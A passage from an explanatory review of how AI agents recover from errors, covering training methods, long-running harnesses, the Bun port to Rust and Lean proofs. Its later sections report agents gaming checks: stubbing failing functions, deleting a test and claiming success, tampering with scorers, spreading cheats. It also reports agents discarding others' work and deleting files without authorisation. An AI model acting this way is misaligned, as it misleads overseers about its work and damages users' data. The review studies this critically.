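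An agent can also crash after a supplier accepts an order but before the program records it, and then nobody can tell from the record whether the order exists. *Nexus* (2026) staged this crash in 24 runs of a six-stage job, using four recovery methods. Every run ended with the correct output, but the outside service logged 174 effects when 144 would have been enough. The runs that combined a record with a service that recognised repeated keys produced no duplicates. But suppressing duplicates doesn't establish whether the original request succeeded, as *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) points out. To establish that, the program has to record the planned action before sending the request, then query the service after a failure.

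### What users report

Evidence from outside the laboratory consists largely of complaints. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) searched public sources for real uses of recovery features in 38 coding agents and other agent systems, and compared these with 12 research systems. The search found 128 reports, at most one for each feature of each system: 19 describe a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, and 10 are unclear.

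Features that restore an earlier state did worst. Resuming from a checkpoint led to full recovery in one of 27 reports, and rollback in one of 15. Some sessions resumed only after the user deleted leftover lock files by hand, and others resumed without their settings. A user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted work. A user of Kilo Code, another coding agent, found that reverting removed the main agent's changes but left those of its sub-agents. Logs did better, with seven full recoveries in 25 reports and no outright failures, because people could use them to work out what had happened and repair it.

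These numbers aren't failure rates, because for 98 of the 128 reports the only evidence from users comes from GitHub issues, which people mostly file when something has broken. A feature that works 99 times in 100 could still have a public record made up almost entirely of failures. Hapuarachchi makes this point too. AI agents also did the first rounds of classification, although Hapuarachchi then checked every label. The reports are more useful as a list of ways recovery features go wrong. The examples from Aider and Kilo Code, for instance, show that an undo command can remove too much or too little.

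None of the 38 systems offered compensation for outside effects, such as automatically cancelling an order an agent had placed, though two could clean up their own internal records after a failed step. Three of the 12 research systems had tested compensation on benchmarks, but Hapuarachchi, who helped build one of the 12, found no public report of anyone using it in real work. The products instead try to prevent outside damage by asking a person for approval or confining the agent to a sandbox. Approval can fail, as when one user of Google's Gemini CLI chose "allow always" to get past a stuck installation and the agent went on to delete their home folders.

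## Training models to recover

A checkpoint helps only if the agent goes back to it, and computer-use agents seldom do so unprompted. Bang and colleagues suggested that this may be because the agents train on runs that only move forward. Several research groups have since tried to train models to recover without a reminder from the scaffold.

### What flawless demonstrations leave out

Developers often train agents to imitate successful runs, a method called supervised fine-tuning. They collect the runs from people or a stronger model, then adjust the agent's weights to make the same actions more likely. But if no run includes a mistake such as opening the wrong folder, the agent gets no examples of how to recover from it. When the agent later opens the wrong folder, it is in a situation its training didn't cover, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

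In the worst case, as *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) explains, the cost of this mismatch grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose an agent has a small probability ε of erring at each step on the demonstrator's path and gets every later step wrong once it has left that path. An error at the first step spoils all T steps and an error at the last spoils one, so the expected number of wrong steps is about

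ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT² / 2

With ε = 0.001, this is 0.05 wrong steps in a 10-step task and 5 in a 100-step task. An agent that returned to the path immediately after each error would average only εT wrong steps, or 0.1 in a 100-step task.

DAgger, an older method, slows the growth of errors by letting the student act and having an expert label each state the student reaches with the right action. The student then trains on those labels. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) describes a variant where the student starts a run and the expert takes over partway and finishes it. Both methods need an expert that can recover from the student's mistakes.

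### SCoRe: rewarding the second answer

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simpler case, in which a model answers a question and then revises its answer without being told whether the first was right. They first used supervised fine-tuning on the model's own attempts, with only successful corrections in one version and pairs of wrong and right answers in another. As training on the pairs continued, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its own new ones. In coding, a model trained on such pairs repaired 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, but revising its own programs lowered its score from 56.1% to 54.3%.

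Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model practises on its current answers, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. But it had another problem, which Kumar and colleagues call behaviour collapse. A model can earn full reward on the training problems either by learning to correct itself or by making its first answer as good as possible and then repeating it. Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning drifted towards repeating their first answer.

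Their method, SCoRe, guards against collapse in two stages. The first rewards only the second answer and penalises the model for changing how it writes first answers, so it can earn more only by revising well. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. The bonus is α for correcting a wrong answer, −α for changing a right answer to a wrong one, and 0 for repeating an answer. The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition problems. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

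| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Fine-tuning on successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Fine-tuning on wrong–right pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

In mathematics, SCoRe mainly taught the model to leave right answers alone. It cut the harm rate (the share of right answers that revision spoils) from 30% to about 2%, but raised the repair rate (the share of wrong answers that revision fixes) only from about 10% to 14.5%. In coding, the model did learn to repair wrong answers. The share of HumanEval problems that went from wrong to right rose from 7.9% to 15.2%.

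Both stages of SCoRe contributed to the improvement. On MATH, accuracy rose by 4.4 points from the first answer to the second, but by only 2.2 points without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus. Revision also made better use of the same computation than independent sampling did. With 32 answers per problem, a majority vote among independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using half of the answers as revisions raised it by 10.5. Kumar and colleagues trained the model to revise only once, however, and it had no tools and made no mistakes whose effects it had to undo.

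### Making lessons from failed runs

*Agent-R* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to agents that act over many steps. It explores a tree of possible runs for each task, some successful and some not. According to *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025), the model then labels each action in a failed run as good, bad or uncertain. Agent-R cuts the run at the first error the model can detect and joins it to a successful run that branched off at the same point. The model trains on the joined runs and repeats the process, now better at detecting errors.

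Cutting the run there teaches the agent to change course promptly instead of finishing a run that will fail. It also means the agent learns nothing from an error the model can't recognise, such as the shop's wrong dates. Across three interactive environments, Agent-R beat the methods it was compared with by 5.59%.

In *Agentic-DPO*, Chen and Yuille (2026) train a student model on expert runs without running the environment again. At each step of an expert run, they sample four possible actions from the student and discard any that match the expert's. They then train the student to prefer the expert's action to its own most likely mistake. In some examples, they also insert an earlier wrong action and its correction into the history and leave the next expert action unchanged. These examples teach the agent to resume the task after a repair, since the history already contains the correction.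 This could counteract self-conditioning, although Chen and Yuille did not test that directly.

On the retail tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service test, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model succeeded 21.7% of the time after ordinary imitation training and 41.4% after Agentic-DPO. Reinforcement learning reached 40.0% but took over eight times as long per training step. For a smaller model on another tool-use test, removing the inserted corrections barely changed the ordinary score but lowered the score on altered versions of the test from 85.5% to 78.5%. Agentic-DPO still trains only on states from expert runs, so its training doesn't cover the states a model reaches after a long series of its own mistakes.

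### ReflectPO: practising from the damaged state

Li and Cai (2026), in *ReflectPO*, measured how often an agent recovers from errors before any special training. They ran Qwen3-8B on the multi-turn tasks of BFCL-v3, a test of calling software functions, and on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. GPT-5.6 Terra marked every clear error in each run and counted it as recovered only if the run showed that the error or its effects were gone.

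| Before training | BFCL-v3 | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one error | 79.38% | 96.04% |
| Steps that were errors | 16.27% | 28.74% |
| Errors recovered | 19.18% | 17.48% |
| Runs with errors in which the agent recovered from all of them | 17.95% | 3.37% |

These recovery rates are much lower than those in ReInBench, but the models, tasks and labelling differ. On τ²-bench, about 93% of the runs ended with an unrepaired error, yet Qwen3-8B completed about a third of the tasks. Many of the errors must have been harmless, unless GPT-5.6 Terra marked errors too strictly.

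During training, ReflectPO has the agent attempt each task eight times and checks the attempts for two patterns. In the first, two attempts begin identically and then diverge, and their outcomes suggest that the choice mattered. In the second, the agent loops, so its last two actions and their results match an earlier pair. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reads the relevant steps and writes a hint about what to reconsider. The scaffold then restores the environment to a point after the questionable steps, adds the hint and lets the agent continue to the end. Because the damage from those steps remains, the agent has to repair it or work around it.

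If the original attempt earned a reward r and the new one earned r′, every action after the restart gets the same credit:

credit = (r′ − r) / σ, limited to between −1 and 1

The scaling factor σ comes from the spread of credits in the current batch. Training makes actions with positive credit more likely and those with negative credit less likely, so if a misleading hint worsens the result, the actions it led to become less likely. Li and Cai remove the hint from the context before updating the weights, so the model learns to take the same actions without it.

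ReflectPO also assigns credit to individual actions in the original attempts, whereas Reinforce++, the standard method it builds on, scores a run by its final outcome. Suppose four of eight attempts with the same opening succeed, for an average reward of 0.5. Three of the eight take one action next, and all three succeed, so that action's credit is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 before scaling. The other five take a different action and only one succeeds, so that action's credit is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3.

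The ablation adds these parts to Reinforce++ separately, all with Qwen3-8B. "Overall" is the combined score on both benchmarks.

| Training | BFCL-v3 | τ²-bench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.75 | 33.55 | 39.64 |
| Reinforce++ | 43.50 | 35.05 | 41.32 |
| With step-by-step credit | 46.88 | 32.73 | 43.23 |
| With credit and practice after diverging attempts | 48.38 | 36.33 | 45.27 |
| With credit and practice after loops | 47.63 | 34.89 | 44.34 |
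| Full ReflectPO | 48.13 | 37.41 | 45.36 |

Better credit assignment, without any practice at recovery, accounted for nearly half of ReflectPO's lead over Reinforce++. Practice after diverging attempts accounted for almost all of the rest, and adding the loops raised the overall score by only 0.09 points.

Reinforce++ reduced errors but left the recovery rate largely unchanged, and ReflectPO raised it by only 2.49 points over Reinforce++. The share of runs with errors in which the agent repaired all of them rose by 2.70 points. About four in five errors still went unrepaired, so most of the improvement in scores probably came from making fewer errors.

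The trained agent could sometimes repair a silent error. In one task, a user wanted a budget equivalent to 20,000 yuan. The agent requested the exchange rate and, in the same step, set the limit to 20,000 dollars, which the tool accepted. It then compared the two results, saw that it had used the wrong currency and changed the limit to 2,857.14 dollars. Unlike the shop's agent, it already had the correct figure in its context.

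### Faulty tools and desktop mistakes

ReflectPO learns from errors in the agent's own attempts. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) add faults to the agent's environment. They collected 24,510 error replies from real tools, sorted them into eight families and injected similar faults into 557 simulated environments. They compared successful and failed runs from nine models to derive 1,170 short rules for recovery.

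Dong and colleagues used these rules to create three kinds of training example. In the first, the agent returns to just before its first error and continues with the relevant rule; in the second, it restarts the whole task with the rule; and in the third, a simulated user corrects it. They kept only continuations that completed the task, and hid the rule from the model during training. A final stage of reinforcement learning mixed normal and faulty tools. The first kind of example gives less practice at repairing damage than ReflectPO does, but removing it hurt results more than removing either of the others.

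Agent-Reflex raised Qwen3-8B's average over five tool-use benchmarks from 40.2 to 58.6. On τ²-bench, its score rose from 26.2% to 62.1% with normal tools and from 14.1% to 38.4% with faulty ones. With faulty tools, the untrained model lost 46% of its score and the trained one lost 38%. The agent became somewhat more robust, but most of its gain with faulty tools came from getting better at the tasks themselves.

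*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the mistakes desktop agents make with those in existing training data. The mistakes in the training data were mainly immediately visible slips, such as a misplaced click. The agents' own mistakes were more often errors in planning or in judging progress, and some could be identified only several steps later.

The RoTS method grows a tree of runs for each task. It branches from fragile points in successful runs to find new failures, and restarts failed runs from the error with advice from neighbouring runs. The model then trains only on the correct steps, with any earlier mistakes left in the context, so it learns to recover from mistakes without learning to make them.

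To test whether models learn more from agents' errors than from human errors, Bu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B separately on four sets of 100,000 examples. In three of the sets, a tenth of the examples showed reflection on an error. They then evaluated the models on the desktop benchmark OSWorld and on GUI-RobustEval, which has 1,216 cases in which an agent takes over a run that has already gone wrong.

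| Ordinary examples | Examples of reflection | Error recognised | Task completed after error | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | None | 15.6% | 10.4% | 15.3% |
| Human | On human errors | 17.2% | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| Human | On agents' errors | 26.6% | 19.5% | 18.8% |
| Agents' | On agents' errors | 32.1% | 22.1% | 21.4% |

Replacing only the reflection examples improved performance far more than adding human examples had, which is strong evidence against relying on human demonstrations. However, the two sets may also have differed in the quality of their reasoning, and the errors came from three other agents rather than the model being trained. Performance peaked when reflection examples made up 10% of the data, and was worse at 30% than with none.

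GUI-RobustEval also shows that recognising an error is not enough to recover from it. GPT-5.1 recognised 33.9% of errors alone and 34.6% when a separate model located the buttons for it. Five steps after the error, it completed 11.2% of tasks alone and 29.1% with that help. RoTS-32B, the larger model trained on the full dataset, completed 41.8% of tasks one step after the error and 33.2% five steps after it.

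### New tools and new kinds of error

Some of these gains carry over to new tools. Li and Cai trained in one collection of synthetic environments and tested on other benchmarks, with uneven transfer. ReflectPO raised Qwen3-8B's success on τ²-bench's airline tasks from 32% to 46% but left its telecom score at about 25%. Chen and Yuille trained a model on one set of tool calls and tested it on real users' requests in BFCL-v3. Plain imitation lowered its score from 56.1% to 51.5%, while Agentic-DPO raised it to 57.2%.

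When Dong and colleagues reproduced Agent-R with Qwen3-8B, it averaged 40.1 on their five benchmarks, compared with 40.2 for the untrained model. It beat the untrained model on two benchmarks and did worse on the other three. Dong and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, but the result is a reason not to assume that a gain in three environments will generalise.

There is less evidence on new kinds of error. In ReInBench, agents that had recovered from one error recovered from later errors of the same type much more often than from errors of a different type. ReflectPO beat the untrained model in all five error categories that Li and Cai examined on BFCL-v3, but they formed those categories from errors in the test runs and did not hold any out of training. Agent-Reflex also improved results on AgentNoiseBench, a separate benchmark that adds faults to existing tests, but Agent-Reflex's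 training had included many common tool faults.

In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, fine-tuning a Qwen3.5 model on 8,577 verified recoveries made it better at taking over runs that other agents had spoiled, especially soon after the error. The model still had difficulty recovering fully when it took over later. On tasks it started from scratch, the share solved within three attempts rose from 9.2% to 24.5%. Fine-tuning on successful runs from the same workflows helped much less, so the benefit didn't come just from seeing more examples of those workflows.

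A fixed set of recovery examples can go out of date, because a model that has learned to avoid its old mistakes makes different ones. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) therefore creates new examples from the model's current errors throughout training.

### Does a reward for the final result already teach recovery?

Reinforcement learning on final outcomes might make these special methods unnecessary. An agent that makes a mistake, repairs the damage and finishes the task earns the same reward as one that makes no mistakes, so training could reward recovery without anyone labelling examples of it.

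Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, using Qwen3-4B before and after such training. They put both versions in identical situations, sampled 16 actions from each and compared their quality. They did this on DeepCoder-MT, where the agent writes code over several turns, and on FrozenLake, a small grid game in which the best move can be calculated exactly. They then repeated the comparison just after inserting a wrong action.

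| Measure | DeepCoder-MT | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model chose better, ordinary situations | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Trained model chose better, after an error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Untrained model succeeded from the error | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Trained model succeeded from the error | 38.5% | 51.3% |

The trained model did better after an error but no better at ordinary steps. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole runs rose while the average quality of single steps fell. The advantage also shrank, and sometimes reversed, when agents had few turns, because repairs take extra turns. This pattern is worrying for work with irreversible actions, because an agent that relies on repairing its mistakes may do well in training and still make one it can't undo, such as deleting the wrong table. Zhu and colleagues reduced the problem by varying the number of turns allowed during training.

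These results seem to contradict Li and Cai's finding that Reinforce++ left the recovery rate largely unchanged. But Zhu and colleagues gave both versions the same inserted errors, while Li and Cai counted the errors each model made by itself. If training first removes the errors that are easiest to repair, the recovery rate can stay flat even as the model gets better at recovering, because the remaining errors are harder. Inserted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones.

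Other studies also disagree on how much training improves recovery. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved recovery after failed commands, but recovery was still the weakest of the abilities it measured. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) studied models that could zoom in on parts of an image. Training mainly kept the tool from causing errors on questions the models would have answered correctly without it, and did little to help them correct wrong answers.

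None of these experiments trained a frontier model. Training on outcomes may help explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from more of its errors than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the two models probably differ in many other ways. On AgentNoiseBench's version of τ²-bench, faulty tools still lowered the scores of two large models, GPT-5.2 from 81% to 61% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 73% to 57%. Both remained well above the 38.4% that Agent-Reflex reached with a small model.

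Small open models are useful for finding causes, because researchers can train two copies that differ in a single respect, as Bu and colleagues did with human and agent errors. But results from small models are a poor guide to how much a frontier model would gain. ReflectPO's overall gain rose from 3.4 points with 4 billion parameters to 5.8 with 8 billion, whereas Agentic-DPO's lead over imitation fell from 25.3 points with 2 billion to 18.0 with 9 billion. A frontier model also makes fewer errors, and those that remain may be the silent or deeply buried kind that these methods have the most trouble using for training.

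## Outside checks and fresh sessions in projects that run for days

Even after training, agents leave many errors unrepaired, and in a project that runs for days those errors have a long time to spread. Engineers therefore split the work into pieces small enough to check and run a verifier, such as a compiler, a test suite or another model, after each one. If the verifier catches a mistake the agent overlooked, the mistake need not ruin the project. Engineers also keep progress notes and a history of every version of the files. The agent starts each new session with an empty context and reads the notes.

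### Working in shifts

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes this approach for software. A large project doesn't fit into one context, so the agent works in sessions, each starting with no memory of the last. Anthropic compares this to engineers working in shifts who arrive knowing nothing about the previous shift.

In the first session, an "initializer" agent splits the specification into a list of tasks. According to Public Notes' *TL;DR*, a summary of the guide, it also writes a script that sets up the software, starts a progress file and saves a first version in Git. In later sessions, a coding agent works through the list one feature at a time and leaves notes for its successor. These devices address failures described in *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*:

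| Failure | Device |
|---|---|
| The agent attempts too much at once and runs out of context halfway, leaving broken code without notes | One feature at a time |
| A later session sees some progress and declares the whole project finished | A list of all the tasks, including those not yet done |
| The agent marks a feature as done without testing it from end to end | A test of the whole feature before the agent ticks it off |
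| A new session doesn't know what happened before | Progress file, version history and setup script |

A new session also starts without the last one's failed attempts in its context, which should help because errors in the context tend to lead to more errors. But notes can pass a false belief to the next session. In the shop example, if the agent had noted "orders copied, row counts match", the next session would have started with a clean context but the same wrong dates. The verifier therefore has to test the work itself rather than rely on the agent's account of it.

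*Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development* (2026) reports that agents in Anthropic's own tests still lost track of the goal or wrapped up early as their context filled, and that they graded their own work too generously, especially in matters of taste such as design. Anthropic responded by dividing the job among three agents: a planner, a generator that writes the code and an evaluator that judges it. First AI Movers' *Harness Design Is Becoming the Real Moat in AI Agents* mentions a six-hour run that produced a program for making retro games and a four-hour run that produced a browser-based music studio.

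A scaffold can also keep a workaround that its model no longer needs. Anthropic added context resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as it approached its context limit. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses these resets as an example of how assumptions about a model's weaknesses go out of date. Early stopping hasn't disappeared, though, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide to one of its newest models, still includes advice for turns that end before the work is done.

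*Long-running Agents* estimates that an engineer can build a working version of the basic pattern in an evening with a short script and a file of tasks, and that most of the effort in commercial products goes into making them recoverable, secure and easy to monitor.

### Retrying until a check accepts

With a verifier in place, the scaffold can have the agent try a piece of work again and again until an attempt passes. How far anyone can trust the accepted attempt depends on how often the verifier passes wrong work. Let q be the share of attempts that are right, a the share of right attempts that pass and f the false-pass rate, which is the share of wrong attempts that pass. Then

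share of accepted results that are right = qa / (qa + (1 − q)f)

Suppose half of 1,000 attempts are right and a verifier passes 95% of the right ones, or 475. With a false-pass rate of 20%, it also passes 100 wrong ones, so 82.6% of the 575 accepted results are right. With a false-pass rate of 2%, it passes only 10 wrong ones, and 97.9% of the accepted results are right. The lower false-pass rate raises the average number of attempts per accepted result only from 1.7 to 2.1.

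Allowing more retries doesn't change these percentages. It raises the chance that some attempt passes, but not the chance that the one that passes is right. On hard pieces, where most attempts are wrong, a lax verifier accepts mostly wrong work:

| Attempts that are right | Accepted results right, 20% false passes | Accepted results right, 2% false passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82.6% | 97.9% |
| 5% | 20.0% | 71.4% |

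The errors also compound across a project. If a job needs 20 pieces like those in the first row to all be right, its chance of success is about 2% with the lax verifier and 66% with the strict one.

The formula assumes that a wrong attempt is equally likely to pass each time. But the agent usually sees why its last attempt failed. It may then fix the fault or change the work just enough to satisfy the check. In the second case, the false-pass rate rises with every retry.

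### Porting Bun in 11 days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of a long run. Jarred Sumner originally wrote Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs, in the programming language Zig. Bun had memory errors, such as freeing the same memory twice, and the compiler for another language, Rust, would reject many of them. In May 2026, Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he is not a neutral witness.

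Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. For each file, one instance of Claude wrote the Rust version, two others reviewed it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Using separate reviewers suits the models' abilities, because in ReflecTool-Bench they diagnosed errors in other agents' dialogues much better than errors in their own.

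One reviewer caught an error that the compiler had missed. The new code passed a block of memory to a library that would free it a moment later, but Rust would already have freed the block automatically. The library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again.

After a trial with three files, Sumner set the agents to work on all 1,448. About two minutes later, agents sharing a folder began running Git commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted changes, including other agents' work. Sumner had Claude add a rule against such commands, then divided the job among four copies of the project, with 16 agents on each.

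Sumner generally responded to bad code by changing the instructions that had produced it rather than fixing the code by hand. At the compilation stage, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the scaffold grouped by file and distributed as a list of tasks. The instructions said to get everything to compile, and some agents took this too literally, replacing the failing functions with empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and both habits stopped within a few hours.

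The last check was Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million individual checks on each platform. The tests are in TypeScript, so they could run on both the Rust and Zig versions. Some of them deliberately exhaust a machine's resources, so Sumner limited the memory and processing power they could use, but the machine still crashed several times.

At first, 972 test files failed. Two days later the number was 23, and on 14 May the full suite passed on all six platforms. Before merging the new version, Sumner confirmed by hand that the tests were running and that none were being skipped.

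Even so, the port introduced 19 known regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version and no longer did. In one, an agent copied a debugging check that contained a line updating a list. Zig runs such a line in every build, but Rust leaves it out of release builds, so the feature worked for developers and broke for users. In another, an agent left a temporary value in place of a size limit, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded that.

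Sumner's team fixed all 19. They also ran 11 rounds of automated security review and a program that feeds unusual inputs to Bun's parsers around the clock, which led to about 15 more fixes. The Rust version also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release. Anthropic has shipped it inside its coding tool, Claude Code, since June, and Willison (2026), a software developer, found signs of it in a copy of the tool.

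The model's work would have cost about $165,000 at public prices, and Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three experienced engineers about a year. But Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and correcting their instructions. The port is therefore good evidence that a very large project can stay on course with close supervision and strong tests, but it tells us little about how agents perform unattended.

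### Proving Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

Tests check only some of a program's behaviour, whereas the checker for Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, examines every step of a proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude used Lean to write the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof took 11 days and contains 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

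A project of this size needs a verifier that almost never accepts wrong work. For an even chance that all 29,500 theorems are right, each accepted theorem can have at most about a 1 in 43,000 chance of being wrong, which is far lower than any ordinary test suite achieves.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reports that although Lean could reject bad proofs, early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng had designed with collaborators at Columbia University, solved the problem. Prove2Me keeps a shared graph that links each statement to the smaller statements from which it follows. Any agent could split a statement further or ask which unproved ones were ready to work on. Each statement had its own file, which Lean could check separately,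 so dozens of agents could work at once without editing the same text. A researcher also gave the agents direction.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a separate effort to prove the theorem in Lean, checked the result. In *FLT* (2026), on the blog Xena, Buzzard reports that the proof compiled and passed a separate checking tool. It covers prime exponents from 17 upwards, and an earlier Lean proof by other mathematicians covers the smaller ones. These checks establish that the proof is correct, but Buzzard points out that the work adds essentially nothing to the mathematics and doesn't give people a readable guide to the modern proof, which is one aim of Buzzard's project.

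In November, Martin and colleagues described a second proof, which 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 finished in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me or a researcher to steer them. The agents used a third as many output tokens as the first proof took, and their proof was a seventh as long. One agent led the other 999. They used an ordinary database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work, and submitted their proofs through Git to an automatic grader.

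The agents in the second run started with a one-sentence sketch of the classical argument, a list of 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements use, and 47 lemmas (smaller results) from the first proof. Martin and colleagues call the run a toy experiment, and it doesn't show that agents could have planned the proof from scratch.

When the agents shared one machine, Martin and colleagues had to stop or restart more than half of the runs with 100 agents because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. For the final run, they gave each agent its own virtual machine, where a classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect. The scaffold also sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to keep going, which suggests that early stopping was still a concern.

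### Passing tests with broken code

Jason Gorman, who trains software developers, argues in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?* (2026) that many long runs only appear to succeed. An agent gets something wrong, declares success and builds the next piece on top of the mistake, which Gorman calls "silent failing". Gorman recommends mutation testing to expose this. A tool puts small deliberate faults into a program, such as changing a plus to a minus, and reruns the tests. If the tests still pass, they would also miss a real fault of that kind.

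Gorman writes that mutation testing usually shows a high chance of undetected faults in such code, but gives no figures. The post also cites a web browser and a C compiler that agents built in long experiments, neither of which worked, according to Gorman. It concludes that there is no corroborated evidence of agents working reliably on long tasks unattended.

Bun's 19 regressions support the point about tests, because the test suite had passed completely without catching any of them. Sumner supervised the port closely, so its success doesn't contradict Gorman's conclusion about unattended agents. The second Fermat proof, published three weeks after Gorman's post, is a better counterexample because nobody steered the agents. But it is one success in a field with an exceptionally strict verifier, and Gorman's claim was about reliability in software.

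### Agents that game the check

Some agents pass a check without doing the work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Selena Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misreported success in about 2% of them. In one session, the agent deleted a test that it couldn't convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests.

How often agents cheat varies enormously between models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and overstepping a boundary.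 One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

The table gives the rates for six of the 20 models. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 come from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. The last column applies the rates to the earlier example with the strict verifier, assuming that wrong attempts involve cheating at Gray Swan's rate, that every cheat passes and that other wrong attempts pass 2% of the time.

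| Model | Runs with cheating | Accepted results that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 97.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 82.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 59.9% |

The last column is only an illustration, since many of the cheats that Gray Swan counts wouldn't fool a verifier. But it shows that how well a verifier works depends partly on the agent it checks. A test suite that works well for an honest agent may be nearly useless for one that looks for ways around it.

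Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, had each run of 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark audited individually. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. The strictest instructions not to cheat cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

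Such measurements can also produce false passes, because human inspectors and model judges can both miss a cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this by planting loopholes in the tasks and making their use detectable by a program.

Agents that share notes can also learn to cheat from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents using six frontier models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, when the shared record of submissions was empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

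Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. In experiments where only the label differed, most agents copied a cheat marked as rejected, but 34% did so when an AI reviewer had rejected it. The cheating also carried over to new work. Given a different problem and an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

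Other agents may learn a cheat from its code even after it has been rejected, which is another reason to leave the details of failed attempts out of shared notes.

### The runs that don't make the news

Both of the 11-day projects succeeded, and both accounts come from people at Anthropic writing about Anthropic's models. Companies have little reason to describe a run that cost $165,000 and produced nothing. If 20 teams each had a 10% chance of success and only the successful ones published, readers would on average see two successes and no failures. Neither account gives the number of comparable projects that people abandoned, so readers can't tell from them how often this way of working succeeds.

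Public experiments avoid this problem because everyone can see them before the outcome is known. On 22 November 2026, the design-tool company Brilliant set a group of agents to work in public on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with an easily checked solution is also easy to solve. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes the project about 20 hours in, when the agents had worked through 5,369 sessions and proved 457 lemmas that passed Lean's check. Maier saw no sign that the question was closer to an answer.

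P versus NP has been open since 1971, so the lack of an answer is weak evidence about the scaffold, but it does show a limit of checking work piece by piece. In the second Fermat proof, people had chosen the 60 statements in advance and knew that together they led to the theorem. Nobody has such a list for P versus NP, and Lean can confirm that a lemma is true but not whether it will be useful.

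## How reliable agents are over whole tasks

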